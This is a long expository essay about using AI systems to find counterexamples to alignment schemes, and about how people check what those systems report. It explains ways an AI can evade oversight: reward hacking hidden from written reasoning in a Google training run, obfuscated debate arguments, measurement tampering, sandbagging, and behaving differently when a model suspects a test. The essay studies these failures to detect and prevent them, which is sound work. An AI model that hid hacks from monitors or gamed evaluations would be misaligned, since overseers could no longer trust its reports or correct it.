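The comparison is biased towards the agents because they tried about 150 methods for each fault, saw the scores and kept the best, while the researchers never saw a score. With so many attempts, their best score is also partly luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a builder can afford a lot of trial and error with agents. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so the researchers' main contribution may be in choosing the tests.

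Chen and colleagues also tried this on a model slightly more capable than the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training.

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of ten percentage points. The model became worse at following instructions with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

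No such score exists for a written alignment scheme. Agents could easily write 150 schemes for ARC's vault, but they would have no reliable way to pick the best one or learn from the others. Someone would have to read and judge the schemes.

### Judging a proposal by reading it

Current models are not very good at finding flaws even in ordinary machine-learning research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results, leaving each paper's hypothesis and the plan for testing it. Reviewers had given 641 of the papers high marks for soundness and 458 low marks. Twelve models had to sort the strong proposals from the weak ones.

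| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals approved | 92% | 36% |
| Weak proposals approved | 74% | 20% |

The strict prompt told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. On average, they rejected more proposals with it but were no better at telling which ones were weak. If half the proposals had been weak, the models would have been right about 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. But by the same measure, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 59% to 68%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

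The conference's reviewers had seen the results, so they may have given some papers low marks for reasons that don't appear in the proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals using the same text the models were given. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound.

A request for a counterexample resembles the strict prompt because it implies that a flaw exists. An AI that approves nearly everything when asked for an opinion could report a flaw in nearly everything when asked for a counterexample, and neither answer would help the builder much.

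The closest test on alignment research is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. One proposal was to measure whether an AI that is trying to get past a monitor benefits from details it can observe only while running, such as delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and a model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

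Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

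The researchers themselves agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, so the 77% applies only to cases they found relatively clear. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

TASTE is only indirect evidence about AI breakers. A model could be bad at predicting which proposal researchers prefer and still find a fatal flaw in one of them. TASTE's proposals also all describe experiments, whereas an AI breaker would often have to attack a scheme that nobody can test yet. No published test appears to give AI systems conceptual alignment schemes and measure how many real flaws they find. The entries to ARC's contest would suit such a test, because ARC has already matched most of them to known counterexamples. But those counterexamples have been public since 2022, so a model might reproduce them from its training data instead of finding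 them independently.

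## How people check a counterexample supplied by an AI

An AI breaker that raises many false alarms can still be useful if people can quickly tell which of its counterexamples are real. How quickly they can tell depends mostly on the counterexample's form. The table lists these forms from easiest to hardest to check.

| What the AI returns | Alignment example | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
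| A certificate | Two reporters written out in full for a predictor with ten variables, with a larger penalty for the honest one | A program calculates both penalties |
| A toy system | A small simulated vault in which training should produce a dishonest reporter | People run the training and compare the reporter's answers with the simulation |
| A prediction about a real model | A reward model will give a high score to any summary that contains a certain word | People add the word to some summaries and look at the scores |
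| A story about a future system | An AI corrupts a computer's memory using undiscovered physics, and the reporter doesn't mention it | People argue about it |

The same flaw can often be shown in more than one way, so people should ask for the one that is easiest to check. For example, ARC's story about a reporter that memorises one predictor becomes a certificate once someone writes out both that reporter and the honest one for a small vault. The certificate covers only that vault, but one case is enough to refute a claim that the penalty always favours honesty.

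Whatever the form, a reviewer has four questions to answer:

1. Does the scenario keep the scheme's assumptions?
2. Is it consistent?
3. Would the training procedure really lead there?
4. Is the outcome clearly bad?

The counterexample is spurious if the answer to any of these questions is no. Careful reading is often enough to answer the first two, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Does it keep the assumptions?

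Suvrit Sra set three requirements for including a result in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*. The refuted statement must have been public before the search began, so that nobody can invent a statement in order to refute it. The counterexample must satisfy all the statement's original conditions. Others must be able to verify it, for example with exact arithmetic, a proof checker, or an interval certificate, which uses guaranteed upper and lower limits instead of rounded numbers.

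These conditions also suit alignment schemes. The builder should settle the wording of the scheme before the AI sees it, and a failure of a slightly different scheme shouldn't count as a counterexample, even if that scheme is more natural.

Checking that a counterexample meets a conjecture's conditions can take much more work than checking that it violates the conclusion. One of Sra's problems, from 2009, is whether polynomials of a certain kind always have non-negative coefficients when written in terms of particular building blocks. GPT-5.6 Pro found one with a coefficient of −2,972, which anyone can confirm by adding seven numbers. To confirm that the polynomial is of the right kind, you have to check that it is symmetric, that 126 other coefficients are positive, and that 25 determinants are positive.

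In August 2026 mathematicians publicly disputed whether a counterexample met the conditions of a conjecture. The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group has an associated object called a von Neumann algebra, which different groups can share. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group is the only one with its algebra if it meets two conditions. It must have Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity, and it must be ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". ICC means that for any operation g except the one that does nothing, you get infinitely many different results if you undo h, do g and redo h for every h in the group.

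OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a disproof of a conjecture by an internal version of its Astra model, with a proof in Lean. J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas objected the next day. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* that Nielsen traced the argument through 37,000 lines of code and concluded that one of the mathematical groups OpenAI used meets neither of the required conditions. Sra mentions the allegation in a footnote and describes the alleged fault as an infinite centre.

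The centre of a group contains the operations that commute with all the others. If g is in the centre, undoing h, doing g and redoing h always gives g, so a group with an infinite centre can't be ICC. *W⁎-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center* (2026) proposes a separate version of the conjecture for such groups. If Nielsen were right, OpenAI's example would therefore not affect Connes's own conjecture.

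Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, so both sides had machine-checked proofs. They disagreed about whether the formal definitions described the right groups, which Lean cannot check. Nielsen's only criticisms of the ICC proof were that some of its steps concern transformed versions of the objects and that it might not cover every operation in the group. These are good places to look for an error, but they don't show that there is one.

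Nielsen had not checked whether OpenAI's other group is ICC, and acknowledged that it might be. But by a theorem of Murray and von Neumann, two groups with the same algebra are either both ICC or both not. So if the other group is ICC and OpenAI's proof that the algebras match is correct, the group Nielsen rejected must also be ICC.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample, a pair of groups found independently with GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, was still sharing Nielsen's abstract, which ends, "The conjecture remains open." The conjecture is not open, because Zhou's groups refute it even if OpenAI's do not.

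A third pair shows what checking the ICC condition involves. In *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, each operation in the simpler group multiplies a list of four numbers by a matrix and then adds a list of four whole numbers. The operation that reverses all four signs looks most likely to fail the condition, because it commutes with every matrix, but it doesn't commute with addition. If you subtract a list m, reverse the signs and add m back, you get the same result as reversing the signs and adding 2m. Each m gives a different result, so there are infinitely many results. The paper then deals with every other kind of operation, and a reviewer has to confirm that it left none out.

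### What a proof checker confirms

A formal proof can make a counterexample very quick to check. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes receiving a 1,076-line Lean file, written by the model Fable, with a claimed counterexample about group schemes. The mathematician first made sure that the code wouldn't delete any files, then confirmed that the statement used only definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library, that it expressed the intended claim, and that the proof compiled. This took less than five minutes.

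It was that quick because the definitions already existed and many people had used them. New definitions are riskier because they may describe something unintended or nonexistent. 梦晨 cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems, which recorded 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems that are true only because nothing meets their conditions. All of them had passed Lean's checks.

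One precaution is to have an AI test the definitions. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours trying to prove a stronger result than the mathematicians thought possible, or to refute a published result that the proof relied on. Success at either would have suggested an error in the formal version. The mathematicians report two problems: a false statement in the literature, which they had translated correctly, and a statement that didn't match its source. A builder who has formalised part of an alignment scheme could likewise ask an AI to prove something absurd from the definitions, such as that every reporter is honest.

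A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used a different argument. A builder needs to know why a scheme fails in order to repair it, so a valid proof with a wrong explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

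Reviews by more AI systems are a poor substitute for a formal proof. On the second day of formalising *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found two arguments with gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed. It then repaired both arguments.

### Is the story consistent?

No compiler can check a story about a future system, so people have to look for contradictions themselves. Christiano's story about imitative generalisation is a useful example because it survived despite containing a real contradiction.

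In the first version, the AI predicts the data by simulating the world atom by atom, so the search for a model that people understand doesn't need to include facts about diamonds or people. But no computer can run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer itself.

The AI must therefore reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way. But Christiano realised that the same problem arises even if the AI doesn't model atoms, as long as it thinks in terms that are unfamiliar to people and that predict the data without mentioning anything people care about. Its concepts could be more detailed than ours, or simpler but strange.

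A reviewer who finds a contradiction should therefore ask whether the failure depends on the impossible detail. If the story still works without that detail, the scheme still has a problem. If each repair needs another unlikely assumption, the reviewer has better grounds for rejecting the story. An AI can make the repairs, but the reviewer has to ask all four questions again about the repaired story, because a repair can violate one of the scheme's assumptions.

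### Does training lead there, and is the outcome bad?

A consistent story can still describe a model that training would not produce. Suppose an AI proposes a reporter that is honest except about thefts by left-handed robbers. If the exception makes the reporter longer without reducing its errors in training, a length penalty favours the honest reporter, so the story fails. The human simulator passes this test because it fits the training answers just as well as the honest reporter. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker only has to show that nothing in the scheme prevents training from choosing the simulator, not that training would choose it.

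Reviewers can make this comparison on paper for simple reporters, but for a large network they usually need an experiment.

The outcome is easier to judge when restated without the AI's commentary. "The reporter deceives its overseers about the integrity of the vault" might mean that the diamond is gone and the reporter says it is there, which is clearly bad, or only that the reporter didn't mention a scratch on the door.

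### Errors that nobody can locate

These checks assume that someone who examines a bad argument carefully enough will find the error. Experiments from 2020 cast doubt on this. They tested debate, a method in which two AIs defend different answers and a human judge decides which is better. The debaters break disputed claims into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can assess. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trying this with people in all the roles, using physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string.

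"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

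Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has no prime factors. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factors by trying one X after another. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could see that one side's proof is much easier to check. They found the dishonest physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

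To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater assumes this claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon relies on many plausible claims, many of them false, without knowing which.

Judges can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are long too. Two honest arguments in the study had each reached around 30 claims before they were half written out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or would fail only if it contained many errors, and they had no solution for other arguments.

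People have good reason to ask an AI breaker for a short counterexample. A long failure story could contain an error that nobody finds and lead people to drop a sound scheme. An AI could also use a long argument to convince people that a real counterexample is spurious.

Their work did produce a remedy for a simpler trick, in which a debater makes an ambiguous statement and later chooses whichever meaning is convenient. The experimenters save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. A reviewer could likewise ask a saved copy of an AI breaker what "the predictor knows" meant in its story.

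### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a form of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. It has two AI players, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
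4. They repeat the process with that claim.

In each round, a human judge decides whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If she predicted an error and was wrong, she loses the same number. If she said Bob was right, she scores zero. In the last round, the judge assesses the remaining claim directly. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

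The stakes grow by a fixed factor greater than 2 in each round. If the factor is 3, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 points, so a win in the third outweighs losses in the first two.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Alice can guarantee herself a reward if she tells the truth and her argument is stable. Bob may start with a false probability, but at some point either he or the judge gives a true one, and Alice wins points for predicting the inconsistency. Brown-Cohen and Irving also prove that if Alice lies, Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero, even with an obfuscated argument. He can do this without finding the error, by choosing probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones, so that her predictions are no better than coin flips. This takes him about as much computation as Alice uses.

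They compare Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one enormous function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't tell where they are, and the programmer may not know either. The reviewer can still refuse to trust it.

An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. For example, if each supporting claim is 90% likely, the main claim might be 95% likely, because it doesn't need all of them to be true. A chain in which every step must hold is much less stable. Ten independent steps at 99% each give a conclusion that is 90% likely, but at 95% each they give only 60%. Small errors in Bob's estimates for the steps can therefore add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they don't know how often real questions have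 such evidence.

They describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because lying isn't rewarded with or without it. That is less reassuring when Alice is an AI breaker. She claims that a scheme fails, and a failure story is usually a chain in which every step must hold. If she can't win with a true but unstable story, people may keep a dangerous scheme.

Discussing the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was recognising honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. The stability condition excludes any argument in which small errors add up, including a proof that needs all its steps.

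Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the error is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result requires Alice and Bob to have similar knowledge and ability, and that it doesn't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model. So people can't rely on the result when they use a weaker, more trusted AI to check a strong AI's counterexample.

Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as finding pleasant claims more probable. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem that could make the method fail. One of his examples was using AI for safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge with that bias would tend to dismiss real counterexamples.

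### The cost of false reports

Even a good reviewer accepts many false counterexamples if most of those submitted are false. Suppose an AI sends 100 counterexamples, of which 10 are real, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer accepts 9 real counterexamples and 9 false ones, so half of those accepted are false. If 50 of the 100 were real, the same reviewer would accept 45 real ones and 5 false ones.

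A second reviewer with the same accuracy could check the 18 accepted reports. If the two make independent mistakes, about 8 real reports and 1 false one will remain. But both reviewers may believe a false story that was written to be convincing. Each extra review also discards some real reports.

AI can also produce reports much faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors.

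The share of real reports can change quickly. At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, about one security report in six used to describe a real flaw, according to its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. In a talk covered by LWN, he said that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30, and he called sending AI-generated reports "terror reporting". He suspected that people sent them for the money, since curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real flaw. If one report in 25 is real, almost three quarters of the reports that the reviewer in the example above accepts will be false.

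Early in 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described ordinary bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a security flaw. Stenberg explains in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) that the project stopped paying for reports mainly to remove the incentive to send badly researched ones, whether or not AI had written them. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

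The quality of the reports then recovered. In March curl went back to receiving them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to Stenberg's later account, summarised in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the number of reports had doubled again, nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, and about 15–16% were real, close to the old rate of one in six. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reports, and AI tools may also have improved, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

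The curl team now receives far more reports and still has to read about six to find one real flaw. Stenberg expected the project to publish a record number of security flaws in 2026, close to 50.

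## Turning a predicted failure into an experiment

If reviewers can't tell by reasoning alone whether training would produce the bad model an AI breaker describes, they can sometimes test the important part of the story on an existing model.

### From a story to a test

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Isolate the causal claim. Remove everything the failure doesn't depend on, and state what is supposed to cause what.
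2. Choose the smallest system in which the cause should have that effect. The experimenters must know the right answers in it, even if the people in the story don't.
3. Name an observable, something measurable that comes out differently if the scheme fails than if it works.
4. Add a control, a comparison that differs only in the supposed cause.
5. Before running anything, write down which result would count against the prediction.

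The prediction behind ARC's human simulator is that a model trained on human labels learns to predict the labeller. An AI might present this as a story about a thief, a perfect fake and undiscovered physics, but the causal claim doesn't depend on those details. If the labels fit both "say what is true" and "say what the labeller would believe", training can produce a model that says what the labeller would believe, even though it could have learned to say what is true.

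Experimenters can test this with arithmetic. Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, mark sums as right or wrong. Ruth checks only the last digit of the answer and Omar only the first. The experimenters train a small language model on these marks, with the marker's name next to each sum, but leave out every sum that Ruth or Omar marked incorrectly, so all the training labels are true, as in the first round of ARC's game.

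The model then sees 347 + 225 = 672, once with each name. The correct answer is 572, so a truthful model rejects the sum both times. Ruth would accept it and Omar would reject it. The experiment measures how much more often the model accepts such sums under Ruth's name than under Omar's. A model that is merely bad at addition should make the same mistakes under both names.

As a control, the experimenters train a second copy on the same sums with the names shuffled, so that its answers shouldn't depend on the name. They also train a third copy on true labels for every kind of sum, to check that a model of this size can learn to reject 672.

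Before training, they might write: "If Ruth's name raises the first model's acceptance rate for these sums by less than five percentage points, the prediction was wrong for this system. If the third model can't reject these sums either, the result doesn't count." The five-point threshold is a judgement, but it is easier to set fairly before anyone has seen the data.

Even if the experiment didn't produce the predicted failure, the scheme would still fail the worst-case standard. The experiment is for people who want to know whether training causes that failure in the models they have.

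### Students and their teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a larger test of the same prediction. A small model stands in for the human labeller, and a larger student model is trained on its labels, including the wrong ones. The paper identifies the human simulator as a possible failure, particularly if the labeller's errors are systematic and easy to learn. The students appeared to overfit to those errors.

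But students can also do better than the models that taught them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 70%. The paper attributes the extra improvement to differences in what the two models had learned.

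Training therefore seems to produce a student that partly copies its teacher and partly uses what it already knows. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this prediction, since a student could reach 75% and still repeat many of its teacher's mistakes. The experimenters have to look separately at the questions the teacher got wrong.

### The vault as a computer program

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of short Python programs based on ARC's vault. The vault in each program is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions, and then the program measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and prints a description of them. Measurement tampering means making the measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. In one program,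 the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

The experimenters know whether the diamond is still in the list, but they withhold this from the detection methods under test. The methods get 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. In another 40%, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. A model that has learned only to predict the measurements can't distinguish these two groups.

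Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They also trained a model on the true answers to show how well a method could do. The model learned these easily for the vault, so a lack of ability in the model couldn't explain a method's failure there.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault, though the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how close they came to the model trained on true answers. In one of the benchmark's three other datasets, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must meet a profit target and sometimes fools the auditor instead. The model trained on true answers detected the deception almost perfectly, and no other method came close. Some classifiers trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they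 usually rated fake successes above real ones. This supports ARC's suspicion that a method can learn the wrong lesson from cases people understand.

However, Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an AI that tampers, and they call the vault their least realistic dataset. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare ways of detecting tampering, but it can't show that an AI would tamper.

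### Alice, Bob and a missing control

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers. A quirky model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the question, but makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". In addition questions, for example, it accepts an answer for Bob only if the first digit is one too high, so it accepts 347 + 225 = 672. Mallen and colleagues made 96 quirky models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions.

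They then tried to recover the right answers from inside the models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice's name, whose answers people could check. The truth and the model's answer are the same on these questions but differ on Bob's, so a probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to predict either one.

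Probes on a network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer. On hard questions with Bob's name, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79. That closed about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on Alice's answers to hard questions (0.87). When the method didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it closed 89%.

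This is encouraging for anyone trying to solve ELK, but the models had to track the truth to produce Alice's answers, and in the addition task they also needed the true sum to compute Bob's. The experiments don't test the case ARC worries about, in which a model's knowledge has no simple translation into human terms.

Mallen and colleagues also built detectors that learned what normal activity looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal question contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed using only the name.

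Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added the missing control by using 16 names for each role and testing the detectors on names that weren't in their training data. This made detection as hard or harder in all but one of the tasks they compared, and often much harder. One detector averaged 0.94 on one language model and 0.79 on another, and no detector worked on every model and task.

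Later work has tried other secrets and other ways of finding them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, instead of an outside probe, to reveal what the model knows.

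### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, too, researchers described a failure before anyone had demonstrated it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to the red objects instead.

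This is now called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in several simple video games. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

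The agent still picks up some coins because they are in its way, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a comparison matters. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result would look like a partial success. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

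An agent that runs to the end of the level might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall there. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so it had learned to move right. But the part of the system that estimates future rewards gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different wrong goals in one training run.

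Another of their experiments resembles the red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials that didn't force it through the red line first. Two of their other set-ups had been proposed earlier on an internet forum. In one, proposed by Matthew Barnett in 2019, the agent earns rewards by opening chests with keys. After training where keys were scarce, the agent still collected all the keys in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

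The experiments confirmed only part of the 2019 prediction. The paper that made it is mainly about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Langosco and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate one. A breaker may likewise predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

### An accidental experiment at Google

Many safety researchers had predicted that a model penalised for discussing bad behaviour in its written reasoning would learn to stop discussing it without necessarily behaving better. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning, which Google does not intend to penalise.

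Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

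If the 26% increase fairly reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Google could tell it wasn't because it had a measurement that didn't depend on what the model wrote about itself.

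Google also had a comparable control run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, since the report compares only two runs and nobody had planned the comparison.

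### What a model organism shows

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a predicted failure so that they can study it. The quirky models and the model with the secret word are examples. Such models show that the failure is possible in a real network and let researchers test detectors and repairs on a case where they know the right answer.

A model organism doesn't show that the failure arises without being deliberately induced, or how often. The quirky models give Bob wrong answers because Mallen and colleagues trained them on wrong answers, so even 96 of them don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. CoinRun is better evidence because the agent learned to run right even though the experimenters rewarded only the coin, though they chose levels in which running right always worked.

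A method that works on one model organism may not work on another. Other researchers had used probes to catch "sleeper agents", language models trained to be untruthful under certain conditions. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector inspired by those probes and found it much less effective on quirky models. Sleeper agents deceive, while quirky models apply a faulty rule, and a future model might fail in some other way.

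### Contrived models

Critics object that someone who designs a model to fail has learned little when it fails. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) anticipated this problem. It predicted that mesa-optimisers would appear mainly in more advanced systems, so producing one at the time would probably have required an artificial set-up.

The objection is strong against claims about how likely a failure is, but much weaker against a claim that it is possible. Researchers can also measure how much the failure depends on the contrivance. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The failure was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's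 position within larger and larger regions of one corner, and the agent still relied on its location until the region was quite large.

A builder can use such results to ask whether real training data are varied enough to prevent the failure. Experimenters should also report how many set-ups they tried, because someone who keeps adjusting a set-up to produce a failure will often get one.

### Weak models and null results

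An experiment on a small model may find nothing because the model isn't capable of the failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will get stuck in a new level, so the experiment won't show what goal it would have pursued. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues excluded some models from their results because those models never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

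A capability check like the third model in the arithmetic experiment removes the clearest of these cases, but it can't rule out that a stronger model would fail. Running the experiment on models of several sizes can reveal a trend. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models, contrary to what a pessimist might expect. But they tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on questions with known answers, whereas ARC's story concerns questions whose answers people no longer know.

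### Models that suspect a test

Using a more capable model creates another problem, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 80% of the time, the experimenters will measure a misbehavior rate of 2%. If they make the scenario more realistic and suspicion falls to 40%, they will measure 6%, even though the model hasn't changed. A model could also misbehave more in a test if it thinks the experimenters want to see the failure.

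A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a confound here, because it can produce or hide the effect being measured, and the experimenters may attribute the result to something else. A control group helps if both groups are equally suspicious, but not if the treatment itself makes the scenario look artificial. In its tests for chemical and biological risks, Google considers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance, since a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might do badly on purpose.

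Experimenters can make scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic did for Petri, and can compare the cases in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But a model that never mentions a test may still suspect one, because training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without a corresponding change in what it does, as Google's accident showed.

The CoinRun agent raises no such doubts, because it has no concept of an experiment. Simple systems like it may therefore give cleaner evidence than frontier models about how training shapes goals. They can't replace frontier models in tests of deliberate deception, though, because a model that can deceive its overseers can probably also reason about whether they are watching.

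## Repairing a scheme or giving it up

Once reviewers accept a counterexample, someone has to decide what happens to the scheme. In program synthesis the software decides, by dropping every design that fails on the new input. The builder of an alignment scheme has more choices:

- dispute the counterexample after all
- add an assumption that rules it out
- patch the procedure, which means changing it to remove that one failure
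- replace the approach with a different one
- argue that no approach of this kind can work

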